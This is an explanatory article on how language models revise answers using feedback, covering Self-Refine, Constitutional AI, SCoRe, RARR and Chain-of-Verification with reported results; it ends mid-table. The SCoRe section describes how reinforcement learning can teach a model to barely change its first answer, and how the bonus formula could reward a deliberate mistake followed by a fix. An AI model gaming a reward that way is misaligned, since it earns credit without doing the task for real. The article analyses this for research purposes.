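# Revising language-model answers with outside feedback: RARR, self-debugging, CRITIC and iterative refinement

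## How a critique-and-revise loop works

A critique-and-revise loop improves a language model's answer after the model has drafted it. The model receives the draft and a critique of it, then writes a new version. The critique can come from a person, a search engine, a test run or the model itself. Most of the well-known designs date from 2022 and 2023. RARR checks an answer's claims by web search and edits the ones that the evidence contradicts, self-debugging repairs programs using the results of running them, and CRITIC uses the same loop with several tools.

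### The loop in symbols

A language model is a probability distribution over text. It assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word, based on the tokens before it. To produce text, a computer draws a token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the input the prompt, the output the completion, and the distribution over completions the policy, written π. Because each completion is drawn at random, the same prompt can produce a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next.

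Let x stand for the task and y(0) for the first answer, a draw from π(· | x). If c(t) is the critique of answer y(t), one round of the loop is

y(t+1) ~ π(· | x, y(t), c(t))

where "~" marks a random draw and everything to the right of the bar is text in the prompt. The model's parameters (or weights), the numbers that training sets, stay the same throughout. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, write almost the same formula with one extra term for the history of earlier drafts and reports. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, also keep the history in the prompt, so that the model has its past mistakes available and is less likely to repeat them.

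The loop has four parts: a first answer, feedback, a revision and a stopping rule. A poor first answer can make revision look more useful than it is. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) traced some published gains to a poor opening prompt. The feedback prompt contained requirements that the opening prompt had left out, and including them from the start worked better than revising. A model other than the one that wrote the first answer can give the feedback or make the revision. In *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models*, Pan, Saxon and colleagues treat the language model, the critic model and the refine model as separate functions.

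Stopping rules vary. Jiang and colleagues stop at the first draft that meets every requirement, or after eight revisions. Madaan and colleagues allow at most four rounds and can stop sooner if the model's own feedback contains a stop signal. The stopping rule matters because a revision can spoil a correct answer. A loop avoids this risk if it reliably stops at the first correct draft, but one that relies on the model's own judgement may continue past it.

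### Where feedback comes from and what it contains

The critique can come from the model itself, using no new information (self-critique), or from a person. A search engine returns passages relevant to the claims in an answer but doesn't grade the answer. An interpreter runs a program and returns its output or an error message, and a test suite compares that output with expected results. An exact checker tests an answer against the full definition of a correct one. For example, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, used an algebra library to check whether an expression equals 24, a short program to check that no two linked points on a graph share a colour, and a plan validator for planning problems.

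Test suites are less reliable than exact checkers. They cover only some inputs, so they can pass incorrect code, and a badly written test can fail correct code. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) describes two such cases from its software experiments.

The least informative feedback is a verdict of right or wrong. Feedback can also include the location of the error, an explanation or a proposed fix. Stechly and colleagues had their graph checker report either that the previous answer was wrong or the specific violation, for instance that vertices 1 and 3 share an edge and are both red. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, supplied the location of the first faulty step in a chain of reasoning so they could measure error correction separately from error finding. Madaan and colleagues ask for feedback that is specific, pointing to a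 phrase in the output, and actionable, naming a change to make.

The source of feedback doesn't determine how detailed it is. An exact checker may report only whether an answer passes, while a model can write a page of criticism of its own answer that is wrong from the start.

### One bug, six kinds of feedback

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced the code-writing model Codex and HumanEval, a set of 164 small programming problems with tests. One problem asks for the sum of the odd numbers at even positions in a list. For the list [5, 8, 7, 1] the answer is 12, because positions count from zero and so 5 and 7 qualify. Suppose a model produces this function, which would be right if positions counted from one:

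```
def solution(lst):
    return sum(v for i, v in enumerate(lst)
               if i % 2 == 1 and v % 2 == 1)
```

The condition `i % 2 == 1` keeps positions 1, 3, 5 and so on. It should read `i % 2 == 0`. The sources might give the following feedback.

| Source | Feedback | Content |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | "The function filters by position and by oddness, then adds up the matches. It looks correct." | A verdict, in this case wrong |
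| A person | "Positions count from zero here, so you are adding up the wrong ones. Change `i % 2 == 1` to `i % 2 == 0`." | Verdict, location, explanation and fix |
| A search engine | A tutorial passage: Python numbers the items of a list from 0. | Relevant evidence, no verdict |
| An interpreter | The function runs without an error and returns 1 for [5, 8, 7, 1]. | An output, no verdict |
| A test suite | Input [5, 8, 7, 1]: expected 12, got 1. | Verdict and a failing case |
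| An exact checker | The function does not meet the specification. For [1] it returns 0 and should return 1. | Verdict that covers every possible list, and a counterexample |

The self-critique could have been right, but the complacent version is realistic for the models of the time. Madaan and colleagues report that 94% of the feedback ChatGPT gave on its own mathematical answers was that everything looked good. A test suite whose only test was the list [3, 3] would also miss the bug, because the correct and faulty functions both return 3. The search result removes the probable cause of the bug but doesn't settle which way of counting whoever wrote the task had in mind.

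*FeedbackEval* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared types of feedback on 3,914 pieces of faulty code, using five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The models repaired the code 57.9% of the time when given test results, 53.1% when told only that the code was wrong, and 49.2% when given messages from code-analysis tools. Written advice from a model that had seen the correct solution raised the rate to 62.9%, but advice from a model that had not seen it yielded only 48.8%, lower than just saying the code was wrong. Dai and colleagues take this as a sign that low-quality guidance can hinder repair. The adviser was a small model, GPT-4o-mini, so the result may have more to do with that adviser than with written advice in general.

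### Two senses of "oracle"

Much of the dispute over these loops concerns the word "oracle", which researchers use in a strict and a loose sense. A strict oracle has the correct answer or applies the task's final check. Huang and colleagues use the strict sense when they compare each answer with the correct label and end the loop as soon as the two match. Oracle stopping means using the correct answer to decide which answers to revise and when to stop. The test suite in the example is a strict oracle if its tests decide whether the task counts as solved, but tests that the model wrote for itself would not qualify.

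In the loose sense, an oracle is any outside source that people trust more than the model. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the term more narrowly. Its "oracle information" includes true answers, human feedback and stronger models, but it lists search engines and code executors separately. A search result is an oracle only in the loose sense, because it can be out of date or irrelevant, and even with a good result the model still has to work out what it means for the answer.

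Huang and colleagues argue that results with a strict oracle have little practical meaning, because anyone who already has the correct answer has little reason to ask a model for it. This objection is convincing for school math problems with an answer key, but much less so for code or formal proofs, where a test suite or proof checker can exist before anyone has a solution.

### Revising the answer or training the model

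A critique can be used to revise the current answer, to train a model on the revised answer, or to train a reward model. Revising the current answer leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so the critique has no effect on later tasks. Developers can also collect revised answers and fine-tune a model on them, which means continuing its training on those examples so that it becomes more likely to produce similar text. Or they can use the judgement in the critique to help train a reward model, which gives any answer a score. These uses also keep different amounts of the critique. A revision prompt includes all of it, a fine-tuning set may include only the corrected text, and a reward model usually outputs a single number.

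That number is typically used in reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, receives a score for each, and is updated to make high-scoring answers more likely. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early example, used human labels to train a reward model, then used the reward model to train the language model. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) contrasts this feedback on a model's own answers with fine-tuning, which teaches the model to reproduce good answers from a prepared dataset. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) classifies revision as "inference refinement", which leaves the model's parameters unchanged, and distinguishes it from "model optimization", which changes them.

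### Fresh attempts and pass@k

Revision has an obvious rival, which is to ask again. Resampling means drawing fresh answers to the same prompt, and the usual measure of its success is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. If one sample is correct with probability p and the draws are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Chen and colleagues put p at 0.17 for a 12-billion-parameter Codex model on the odd-numbers problem above. At that rate, ten fresh samples would include a correct function about 84% of the time without any critique.

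Nobody knows p exactly, and putting an estimate of it into the formula gives a biased result. Chen and colleagues instead draw n samples (200 in their case), count the m correct ones and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all k-sized groups of samples that contain no correct one. Averaged over HumanEval, Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample and 70.2% with 100.

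The second figure depends on having a way to pick a correct sample out of the hundred. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the best of k samples, picked by an oracle that knows the tests. With a further-trained version of Codex, picking by the tests solved 77.5% of the problems, while picking the sample with the highest average token log-probability under the model solved 44.5%.

The estimator also assumes independent draws, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses, so it does not apply to the successive answers of a loop, where each revision depends on the draft before it. One can instead compare a loop's success rate after k answers with pass@k for k fresh ones, using the same checker for both. This comparison still favors the loop if the critiques require extra model calls. Huang and colleagues count three calls for one round of self-correction and five for two.

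### The positions

Madaan and colleagues argue that self-critique is enough. They used one model as writer, critic and reviser, and report an average gain of about 20 percentage points over seven tasks. Almost none of that gain came from mathematics, where GPT-4's score rose from 92.9% to 93.1%.

Kamoi and colleagues conclude that a model needs outside evidence to correct itself. They surveyed work up to May 2024 and found no reliable demonstration, on general tasks, of a model correcting itself using feedback produced by prompting alone. Reliable external feedback did help. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) supports this conclusion with a cleaner experiment that kept the candidate answers, the prompt and the decision rule fixed and changed only the checker. The model that had solved the problems judged its own derivations sound about ten times as often as an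 independent checker did.

Other researchers prefer to use critiques to train the model. Pan and colleagues call correction during training the ideal scenario because it fixes the model before anyone uses it. But they note that outsiders may be unable to fine-tune a large closed model, and that the feedback may not exist yet at training time.

Finally, fresh attempts may work as well as revisions. Stechly and colleagues gave GPT-4 up to 15 rounds on graph-colouring problems with an exact checker. It solved 38% of them when the checker returned only a correct-or-incorrect verdict and 34% when it listed every error. With 15 fresh attempts at the unchanged prompt and the same checker, it solved 40%. But on a block-stacking task in the same study, GPT-4 solved 87% when the checker identified the first error and 68% with 15 fresh attempts, so critique sometimes helped more. GPT-4 is also an old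 model. With exact feedback and up to eight revisions, GPT-5.6 Sol met all the requirements in 99.8% of Jiang and colleagues' constrained-writing cases, while the small Qwen3 1.7B did so in 17.4%.

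## The case for letting a model criticise itself

Supporters of self-critique point out that checking an answer is often easier than finding one. In the satisfiability problem (SAT), for example, the task is to assign true or false to each variable so that a logical formula is true. With 50 variables there are more than a quadrillion combinations, but checking one only requires substituting its values into the formula. A model that can't reliably find a solution may still be able to detect that its proposed one fails.

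*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) applies this reasoning to text generation. Finding the most probable response to a prompt is NP-hard in the worst case, meaning no known method always does it quickly, but computing the model's probability for a given response is easy. A probable response can still be wrong, though. In the Codex experiment above, picking samples by log-probability solved far fewer problems than picking them by whether they passed the tests.

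*Mind the Gap* (2024) turns the idea into a quantity, the generation-verification gap. Let J(f) be the average quality of the answers from a generator f. A verifier g then scores the answers, and those with better scores count for more. The gap is the resulting change in average quality:

gap(f, g) = J(f reweighted by g) − J(f)

In self-critique, the same model writes the answers and judges them. If choosing among its own answers makes the model more accurate, its judgements contain information its first answers did not use. The model gains nothing if it always gives the same answer, because there is nothing to choose between. A model that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point, and its few remaining errors are likely to be subtle.

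A first draft may also leave out things the model could have supplied. Madaan and colleagues compare such a draft to a hasty email that says "Send me the data ASAP", which the writer rereads and makes more polite. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* that strong models can often fill in part of a mathematical proof when they see the rest, even if they can't write the whole proof from scratch. A draft likewise gives the model something to work from.

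Self-critique needs no search engine, test suite or answer key, so it can be used on essays and conversation, where no exact checker exists. Yang and colleagues add that expert supervision is expensive and that human feedback may become less informative as models approach human ability in some fields.

### Self-Refine: one model in three roles

Self-Refine, which Madaan and colleagues published in 2023, runs the loop with three prompts to the same model, one for drafting, one for feedback and one for revision. The critique is therefore a draw from the model that wrote the answer:

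c(t) ~ π(· | p_feedback, x, y(t))

where p_feedback is the feedback prompt.

Each prompt contains a few worked examples. The drafting prompt pairs tasks with answers, the feedback prompt adds a critique of each answer, and the revision prompt adds an improved answer. The researchers wrote many of these examples by hand, so the method uses some human guidance, though far less than a training set would need.

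The loop stops after four rounds or when the model outputs a stop signal, and it normally returns the last draft. For tasks where later drafts can be worse, it returns the draft the model gave the highest score. In one run on inventing an acronym, the scores over four rounds were 11, 17, 12 and 17 out of 25.

In one of the paper's examples, someone mentions an interest in playing table tennis. The draft reply says this sounds fun and is "a great way to socialize and stay active". The critique scores the reply from 1 to 3 on each of ten qualities, for a total of 20 out of 30. It gives full marks for relevance and safety but only 1 for being informative, because the reply includes nothing about how to play. The revision calls table tennis a great hobby, asks "Have you ever tried it before?" and recommends beginner tutorials on YouTube. It is more useful than the draft, although it still includes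 nothing about how to play.

The seven tasks ranged from conversation to school mathematics. These are the results for GPT-4, the strongest model tested:

| Task | Measure | Without Self-Refine (%) | With Self-Refine (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational replies | Comparisons won | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | Comparisons won | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Inventing acronyms | Comparisons won | 30.4 | 56.0 |
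| Making code readable | Variables with suitable names | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Writing with 20–30 required concepts | Concepts covered | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Making code faster | Programs optimised | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| School mathematics | Problems solved | 92.9 | 93.1 |

For the first three rows, a language model compared the two outputs and chose the better one or declared a tie, so the two numbers are the shares of comparisons each output won. The 49-point difference for conversation is therefore a margin of victory, not a 49% increase in problems solved. The average gain of about 20 points mixes both kinds of number. Human judges also favoured Self-Refine. In blind comparisons by the researchers themselves, it won 48% of the conversations and the direct reply won 20%.

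Self-critique suits tasks where the text must include a given set of concepts, because a model can easily spot a missing word after drafting, even if it overlooked the word while writing. However, Huang and colleagues showed that a better initial prompt could achieve the same result on this task. In mathematics, the model usually failed to notice its mistakes.

The content of the critique mattered more on some tasks than others. On sentiment reversal, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none. On code speed, the corresponding scores were 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8, so the model kept most of its performance without any critique. Madaan and colleagues also read 35 failed cases from the code-speed and mathematics tasks. In 33% the critique put the error in the wrong place, in 61% it proposed an unsuitable fix, and in only 6% the model mishandled good advice.

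The loop also needed a capable model. Vicuna-13B, a small open model, often repeated its draft or invented a conversation instead of revising. When ChatGPT criticised and revised Vicuna's mathematics answers, the solve rate rose from 24.2% to 40.5%. ChatGPT solved 74.8% of the same kind of problems on its own, so revising Vicuna's drafts worked much worse than starting again. All of these models are now several generations old, so the figures are of historical interest.

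### Constitutional AI: training on the rewrites

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic had already used self-critique to produce training data. They wanted an assistant that would refuse harmful requests and explain why, without people having to label harmful answers. Human guidance on harm came from 16 written principles and a few worked examples.

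The method started with a model that had been trained on human feedback to be helpful but not to avoid harm. The model answered a prompt designed to provoke a harmful reply, criticised its answer according to a randomly chosen principle, and rewrote it. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. In its critique, the model says that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal, and in its rewrite it advises against the hacking. The model repeated the critique and rewrite four times per prompt, with a new random principle each time.

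This produced about 730,000 rewrites from 182,831 prompts. Bai and colleagues fine-tuned a fresh pretrained model on them, mixed with ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful. The training examples paired each original prompt with a rewrite and left out the critique, so the new model learned to give the safer answer without first drafting and critiquing another one.

Crowdworkers found this model less harmful than the helpful-only model, but more harmful than one trained on human judgements of both helpfulness and harm. They also found it less helpful than either. It needed a second stage, reinforcement learning from a model's comparisons of answers, to become less harmful than the models trained on human judgements of harm.

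Bai and colleagues also tried asking for a rewrite without a critique. Small models then produced more harmful rewrites, but for large models the difference was slight. The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet its rewrites were generally safer than the drafts. The instruction to remove harmful content may explain much of this improvement. The researchers still kept the critiques, partly because they made the reasoning easier to inspect.

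### SCoRe: training the second attempt

Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model to correct its own answers. Their method, SCoRe, gives the model two attempts at each problem. After the first attempt, they tell the model that there might be an error and ask it to fix any it finds. They use the same instruction whether the answer is right or wrong, and the model writes no separate critique. In one example, the first attempt correctly reduces a problem to finding the remainder when 192 is divided by 7, but gives 1. The second attempt gives the correct answer, 3.

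Before training, the second attempt did more harm than good. The table shows results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH, a set of competition problems. The last two columns give shares of all problems.

| Training method | First attempt correct (%) | Second attempt correct (%) | Wrong to right (%) | Right to wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Fine-tuning on the model's successful corrections | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
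| Fine-tuning on wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| The same pairs plus examples of leaving right answers alone | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

Kumar and colleagues found two reasons why fine-tuning on corrections failed. First, the training examples contained the original model's mistakes, but the fine-tuned model made different ones, and it got worse at correcting its own first attempts even as it got better at correcting the original model's. Second, the model learned to leave its answers unchanged. In the fourth row it never turned a wrong answer into a right one.

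Reinforcement learning solves the mismatch between the answers a model is trained to correct and those it actually writes, because the model practises on answers it has just written. However, ordinary reinforcement learning still taught the model to give its best answer first and then barely change it, since this earns as much reward on the training problems as real correction.

SCoRe deals with this in two stages. The first rewards only the second attempt and penalises the model for letting its first attempts drift from those of the original model. It therefore has to improve by correcting. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for progress. If r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the total reward, leaving aside the penalty for drifting from the original model, is

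r(y₁) + r(y₂) + α[r(y₂) − r(y₁)]

where y₁ and y₂ are the two attempts and α sets the size of the bonus. Suppose α is 2. Going from wrong to right earns 3, being right twice earns 2, being wrong twice earns 0, and spoiling a right answer earns −1. Taken literally, this pays more for a mistake followed by a fix than for two right answers. The MATH model doesn't seem to have exploited that, since its first attempts improved too.

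On MATH, the model trained with SCoRe improved by 4.4 points between its first and second attempts, while the original model lost 11.2 points. The paper's headline gain of 15.6 points is the difference between these two changes. Ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers is a more demanding comparison. It reached 61.8% on the first attempt, while SCoRe reached 64.4% using two. SCoRe's result on HumanEval was stronger. The second attempt raised accuracy from 52.4% to 64.6%, compared with a rise from 53.7% to 56.7% for Gemini 1.0 Pro without SCoRe training.

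During SCoRe's training, a checker compared each solution with the known answer or ran the program's tests. At test time the model had no checker and had to decide for itself whether to change its answer. SCoRe shows that a model can learn to correct itself without outside feedback at test time, provided that reliable answers are available during training. *ThinkTwice* (2026) continues this work by alternating between training a model to solve a batch of problems and training it to refine its own solutions to them.

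### Reasoning models on their own

Newer reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, and often check and change their work along the way, so some self-critique now happens during the first draft. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined, among other questions, whether a separate round of self-critique still helps. It tested 34 models on 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities.

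Each problem had a checklist of about ten yes-or-no requirements, and an answer passed only if GPT-4.1 judged that it met them all. The models had up to five turns. In self-refinement, they received no feedback and could stop at any turn. In guided refinement, they were told which requirements their last answer had missed.

| Model | First answer (%) | Fifth turn, no feedback (%) | Fifth turn, guided (%) |
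|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4 | 21.8 | 95.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 91.4 |

Without feedback, no model gained more than 2.6 points overall, though some gains in individual subjects were larger, such as 7.8 points in law for Claude Opus 4.1. DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 70% fewer reasoning tokens after its first turn, and in later turns it mostly confirmed that its existing answer was consistent.

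The high guided scores relied on oracle feedback in the strict sense, because the feedback came from the same checklist used to grade the answers. In a fairer test of self-critique, models saw the full checklist and had to work out what needed fixing. Gemini 2.5 Pro then reached 75.8%. Lee and colleagues conclude that models can often make a correction but struggle to identify what needs correcting. This is plausible, though many of the checklists came from reference answers, so showing them may also have given away part of the solution. A model can also fail to guess a marker's requirements without overlooking an error.

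Self-critique does better when the question contains everything needed to check the answer. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave five models a second pass with no outside feedback. On SAT problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 75.6% to 93.6% and Gemini 3 Pro from 97% to 100%. No model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. These results are what the argument about easy checking predicts, and Gemini's small gain also fits the ceiling described in *Mind the Gap*.

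Results elsewhere were less consistent. DeepSeek V3.1 improved from 13.5% to 20.0% on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. On a set of multiple-choice reasoning problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. In the word game Codenames, it replaced its first clue about 99% of the time and scored worse. Stav and colleagues did not compare the second pass with a fresh attempt, so extra computation may explain some of the gains.

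Small models also give mixed results. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) found that adding an explicit critique raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy from 55.6% to 58.0% on a 500-problem mathematics test. On a harder set of 30 competition problems, the model went from solving none to solving two. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) reports that, beyond some point, small models become less accurate as their self-correction reasoning gets longer.

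Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found that almost every new refinement system bases its critiques on an outside signal, such as a program's output or retrieved text, instead of relying on self-critique alone. One reason, according to Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, is that a model that makes an error because it lacks a fact can't supply that fact in its own critique.

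## Checking claims by search and editing them: RARR

A search engine can supply a fact that the model lacks. *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that looks up the claims in a finished passage and edits those that the search results contradict. The name stands for "Retrofit Attribution using Research and Revision".

More commonly, a system searches first and puts the documents it finds in the prompt. The model can still ignore the documents, contradict them or add details they don't contain. Searching after the model has written its answer can catch these errors. It also works with any model, including closed ones, because it needs only the text.

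### How to score an edit

Gao and colleagues call the task "editing for attribution". The input is a passage x. The output is an edited passage y and an attribution report A, a short list of web snippets that support y.

Human raters score attribution one sentence at a time. A sentence s earns 1 if a typical reader would accept the statement "According to A, s", and 0 otherwise. This judgement has the name AIS, for "attributable to identified sources", and the passage's score is the average:

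attribution(y, A) = average of AIS(s, A) over all sentences s in y

One unsupported detail costs a sentence its whole point. During development Gao and colleagues replaced the raters with a model that estimates NLI(e, s), the probability that snippet e implies sentence s:

automatic attribution(y, A) = average over s of the highest NLI(e, s) for any e in A

Attribution alone is easy to game. An editor could throw the passage away, paste in any web page and list that page as the source. Every sentence would have perfect support, but the answer would be gone. The second score therefore measures how much of the original survives. Raters give intent(x, y) a 1 if the edit completely preserves what the passage was trying to convey, and a 0 if it doesn't. The other ingredient is the edit distance Lev(x, y), the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn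 x into y:

similarity(x, y) = max(1 − Lev(x, y) / length(x), 0)

preservation(x, y) = intent(x, y) × similarity(x, y)

The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two averages:

F1 = 2 × attribution × preservation / (attribution + preservation)

A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so the pasted web page scores zero. Because none of these formulas requires a reference answer, they can be used on almost any kind of text.

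### A worked example: the nasal cycle

RARR uses PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, for most of its steps. Each step has its own prompt with a few worked examples. One example is a passage about the nasal cycle, in which airflow alternates between the nostrils. It includes the sentence "When you sleep, you switch about every 45 minutes."

PaLM first writes questions that cover everything in the passage that needs checking. For the nose passage, these include "Does your nose switch between nostrils?" and one about how often the switch happens. The system samples three sets of questions and pools them, since a single set may miss something.

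The system sends each question to Google Search and takes the top five pages. It slides a window of four sentences across each page, scores every window for relevance to the question, and keeps only the highest-scoring one. For the question about frequency, the top window gives an average of about two hours and cites a small 2016 study.

Next, in the agreement check, PaLM writes out the answer that the passage implies and the answer that the snippet implies, then checks whether they match. Here one answer is 45 minutes and the other is two hours, and this mismatch serves as the critique of the passage.

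PaLM edits the passage only if the check finds a disagreement. It first identifies the words that disagree with the evidence, then rewrites the passage with as little change as possible, for example by changing "45 minutes" to "2 hours". The system rejects any edit with an edit distance above 50 characters or half the length of the text. It then moves to the next question and snippet, using the current version of the passage.

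The nose edit takes seven single-character changes in a passage of about 170 characters, which gives a similarity of 0.96. The edit is also slightly wrong, because the corrected sentence is still about sleep and the snippet gives only a general average, with no mention of sleep.

Finally, the system picks at most five snippets for the report. It tries every combination and keeps the one that best covers the questions q₁ to q_N:

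coverage(A) = sum over i of the highest relevance(qᵢ, e) for any e in A

### Results against EFEC and LaMDA

Gao and colleagues tested RARR on three sets of 150 passages each. PaLM wrote answers to factual questions from Natural Questions and chains of reasoning for yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA. LaMDA, Google's dialogue model, wrote the third set, which consisted of conversational replies for QReCC.

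The researchers compared RARR with two older systems. EFEC (Evidence-based Factual Error Correction) is a smaller model fine-tuned to correct text from evidence, and it received the snippets that RARR had found. LaMDA has its own routine for running searches and rewriting a reply, and raters judged its output against the documents it had retrieved itself. All figures below are percentages or scores out of 100.

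| Passages | System | Attribution before | Attribution after | Intent kept | Preservation | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | EFEC | 35.4 | 48.3 | 16.0 | 10.4 | 17.1 |
| | LaMDA | 18.3 | 30.4 | 26.0 | 21.1 | 24.9 |
| | RARR | 35.4 | 43.4 | 90.0 | 83.1 | 57.0 |
| StrategyQA | EFEC | 24.5 | 51.7 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 7.1 |
| | LaMDA | 15.8 | 27.0 | 40.0 | 33.7 | 30.0 |
| | RARR | 24.5 | 31.5 | 92.6 | 84.6 | 45.9 |
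| QReCC | EFEC | 13.2 | 48.7 | 39.7 | 23.7 | 31.9 |
| | LaMDA | 16.0 | 27.1 | 21.3 | 12.0 | 16.6 |
| | RARR | 13.2 | 28.3 | 95.6 | 78.1 | 41.5 |

RARR's first combined score is 2 × 43.4 × 83.1 / (43.4 + 83.1) = 57.0. EFEC achieved higher attribution on all three sets, largely by cutting text. For example, one passage about an Indian pay commission named its chairman and dated its report to 2016. EFEC reduced the passage to one sentence, which correctly dated the commission to 2014 but left out most of the other details. RARR changed only the 2016 date, to 2015. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven, because EFEC was trained on single sentences and LaMDA was not designed to preserve a text.

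The combined score can also be high for a system that edits nothing. A system that attached RARR's snippets to the Natural Questions passages without editing them would score 35.4 for attribution and 100 for preservation, for an F1 of 52.3. That is well above EFEC and LaMDA, and RARR's editing adds fewer than five points to it. On the conversational replies, the F1 is 23.3 without editing and 41.5 with it, so editing helped much more there.

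To estimate the best possible score, Gao and colleagues edited 30 Natural Questions passages by hand until the evidence supported every sentence. Their edits scored 88 for preservation, which gives an F1 of 93.6 with perfect attribution. RARR's preservation score was close to the human one, so nearly all of its shortfall was in attribution. They suspect that closing much of that gap would require better search.

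The RARR paper also checked whether the edited passages remained useful. PaLM read each passage and extracted a short answer to the original question. On Natural Questions, RARR's edits raised the accuracy of these answers by roughly 5%. On StrategyQA, accuracy fell slightly for every system, by up to 2.6%.

### What each component contributes

The researchers removed parts of RARR and measured the effect using the automatic attribution score and character similarity. Together, these measures gave the full system a score of 68.1 on Natural Questions.

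Without the agreement check, PaLM edited the passage to fit every snippet, and the score fell to 62.8. In one case, the passage attributed the arrival of a starfish on the Great Barrier Reef to ocean currents. The snippet described ships' ballast water as a major route for invasive marine species. PaLM replaced the currents with ballast water, although the snippet contained nothing about this starfish. But on StrategyQA, the score was 60.0 with or without the check.

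Using the whole passage as a single search query lowered the Natural Questions score to 63.8. Searching for each sentence separately gave 67.8, which differs from the full system's score by an amount well within the variation between runs. But the sentence queries depended on web pages with similar wording. When the researchers excluded Wikipedia from the search results, the sentence queries' score dropped to 60.3, while the score with RARR's questions was still 64.3.

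Searching with a question may also be more neutral than searching with the claim itself. One passage stated that California grows the most peaches, and a search for that sentence found an article repeating it. Searching "Which state produces the most peaches?" instead found a newer article reporting that South Carolina had overtaken California.

Model size mattered more for editing than for writing questions. Using a 62-billion-parameter PaLM to write the questions lowered the score only slightly, to 67.4, but using it for editing as well lowered the score to 64.4.

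### Where RARR goes wrong

RARR can make a true statement false when it relies on irrelevant evidence. One passage correctly stated that the police drama *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC from 1988 to 1992. The search returned an accurate page inviting people to watch the show on MeTV, a channel that shows reruns. PaLM wrongly treated the page as relevant to the claim, and RARR changed NBC to MeTV but kept the dates.

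Correcting a fact can also break the reasoning that follows from it. Asked whether Homer Simpson needs two hands to count to five, the model began with the premise that he has five fingers and concluded that one hand is enough. RARR found a source and changed five fingers to four but left the conclusion as it was, so the passage now had Homer counting to five on a hand with four fingers. RARR handles each question separately and has no step for checking whether the edited passage still makes sense.

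Unsupported claims are a larger gap. RARR edits when a snippet disagrees with the passage, so an invented claim about a subject that no page discusses will normally survive. RARR tends to keep both inventions that should be removed and statements that need no source, such as "I agree". On news summaries, where many of the people were obscure and a search could find someone else with the same name, the automatic attribution score fell from 18.3 to 16.9 after editing. Preservation was 92.9 because RARR changed almost nothing.

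A passage can be perfectly attributed and still be false, because Gao and colleagues count a sentence as supported if any source supports it, even if another source contradicts it. The user still has to decide whether to trust the source.

### Chain-of-Verification: the same questions without a search

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, also used questions to check a draft, but had the model answer them from memory. The model drafts a response, writes questions that test its claims, answers the questions, and writes a final version that takes the answers into account. In the better versions of this form of self-critique, the model answers without seeing the draft, so it can't simply copy its own mistake.

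For instance, a model asked for politicians born in New York listed Hillary Clinton and Michael Bloomberg. When asked separately where each was born, it correctly answered Chicago and Boston, and the final list left them out. In tests with Llama 65B, an open model from Meta, about 17% of the names in such lists were correct, while the model answered about 70% of the individual verification questions correctly. Open questions worked better than yes-or-no questions, where the model tended to agree with the stated fact whether or not it was right.

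The largest test used biographies. FactScore is the percentage of a biography's facts that an automatic checker finds supported. Multiplying it by the average number of facts per biography gives a rough count of the supported facts, and the rest are unsupported.

| Method | FactScore | Facts per biography | Supported (approx.) | Unsupported (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 55.9 | 16.6 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
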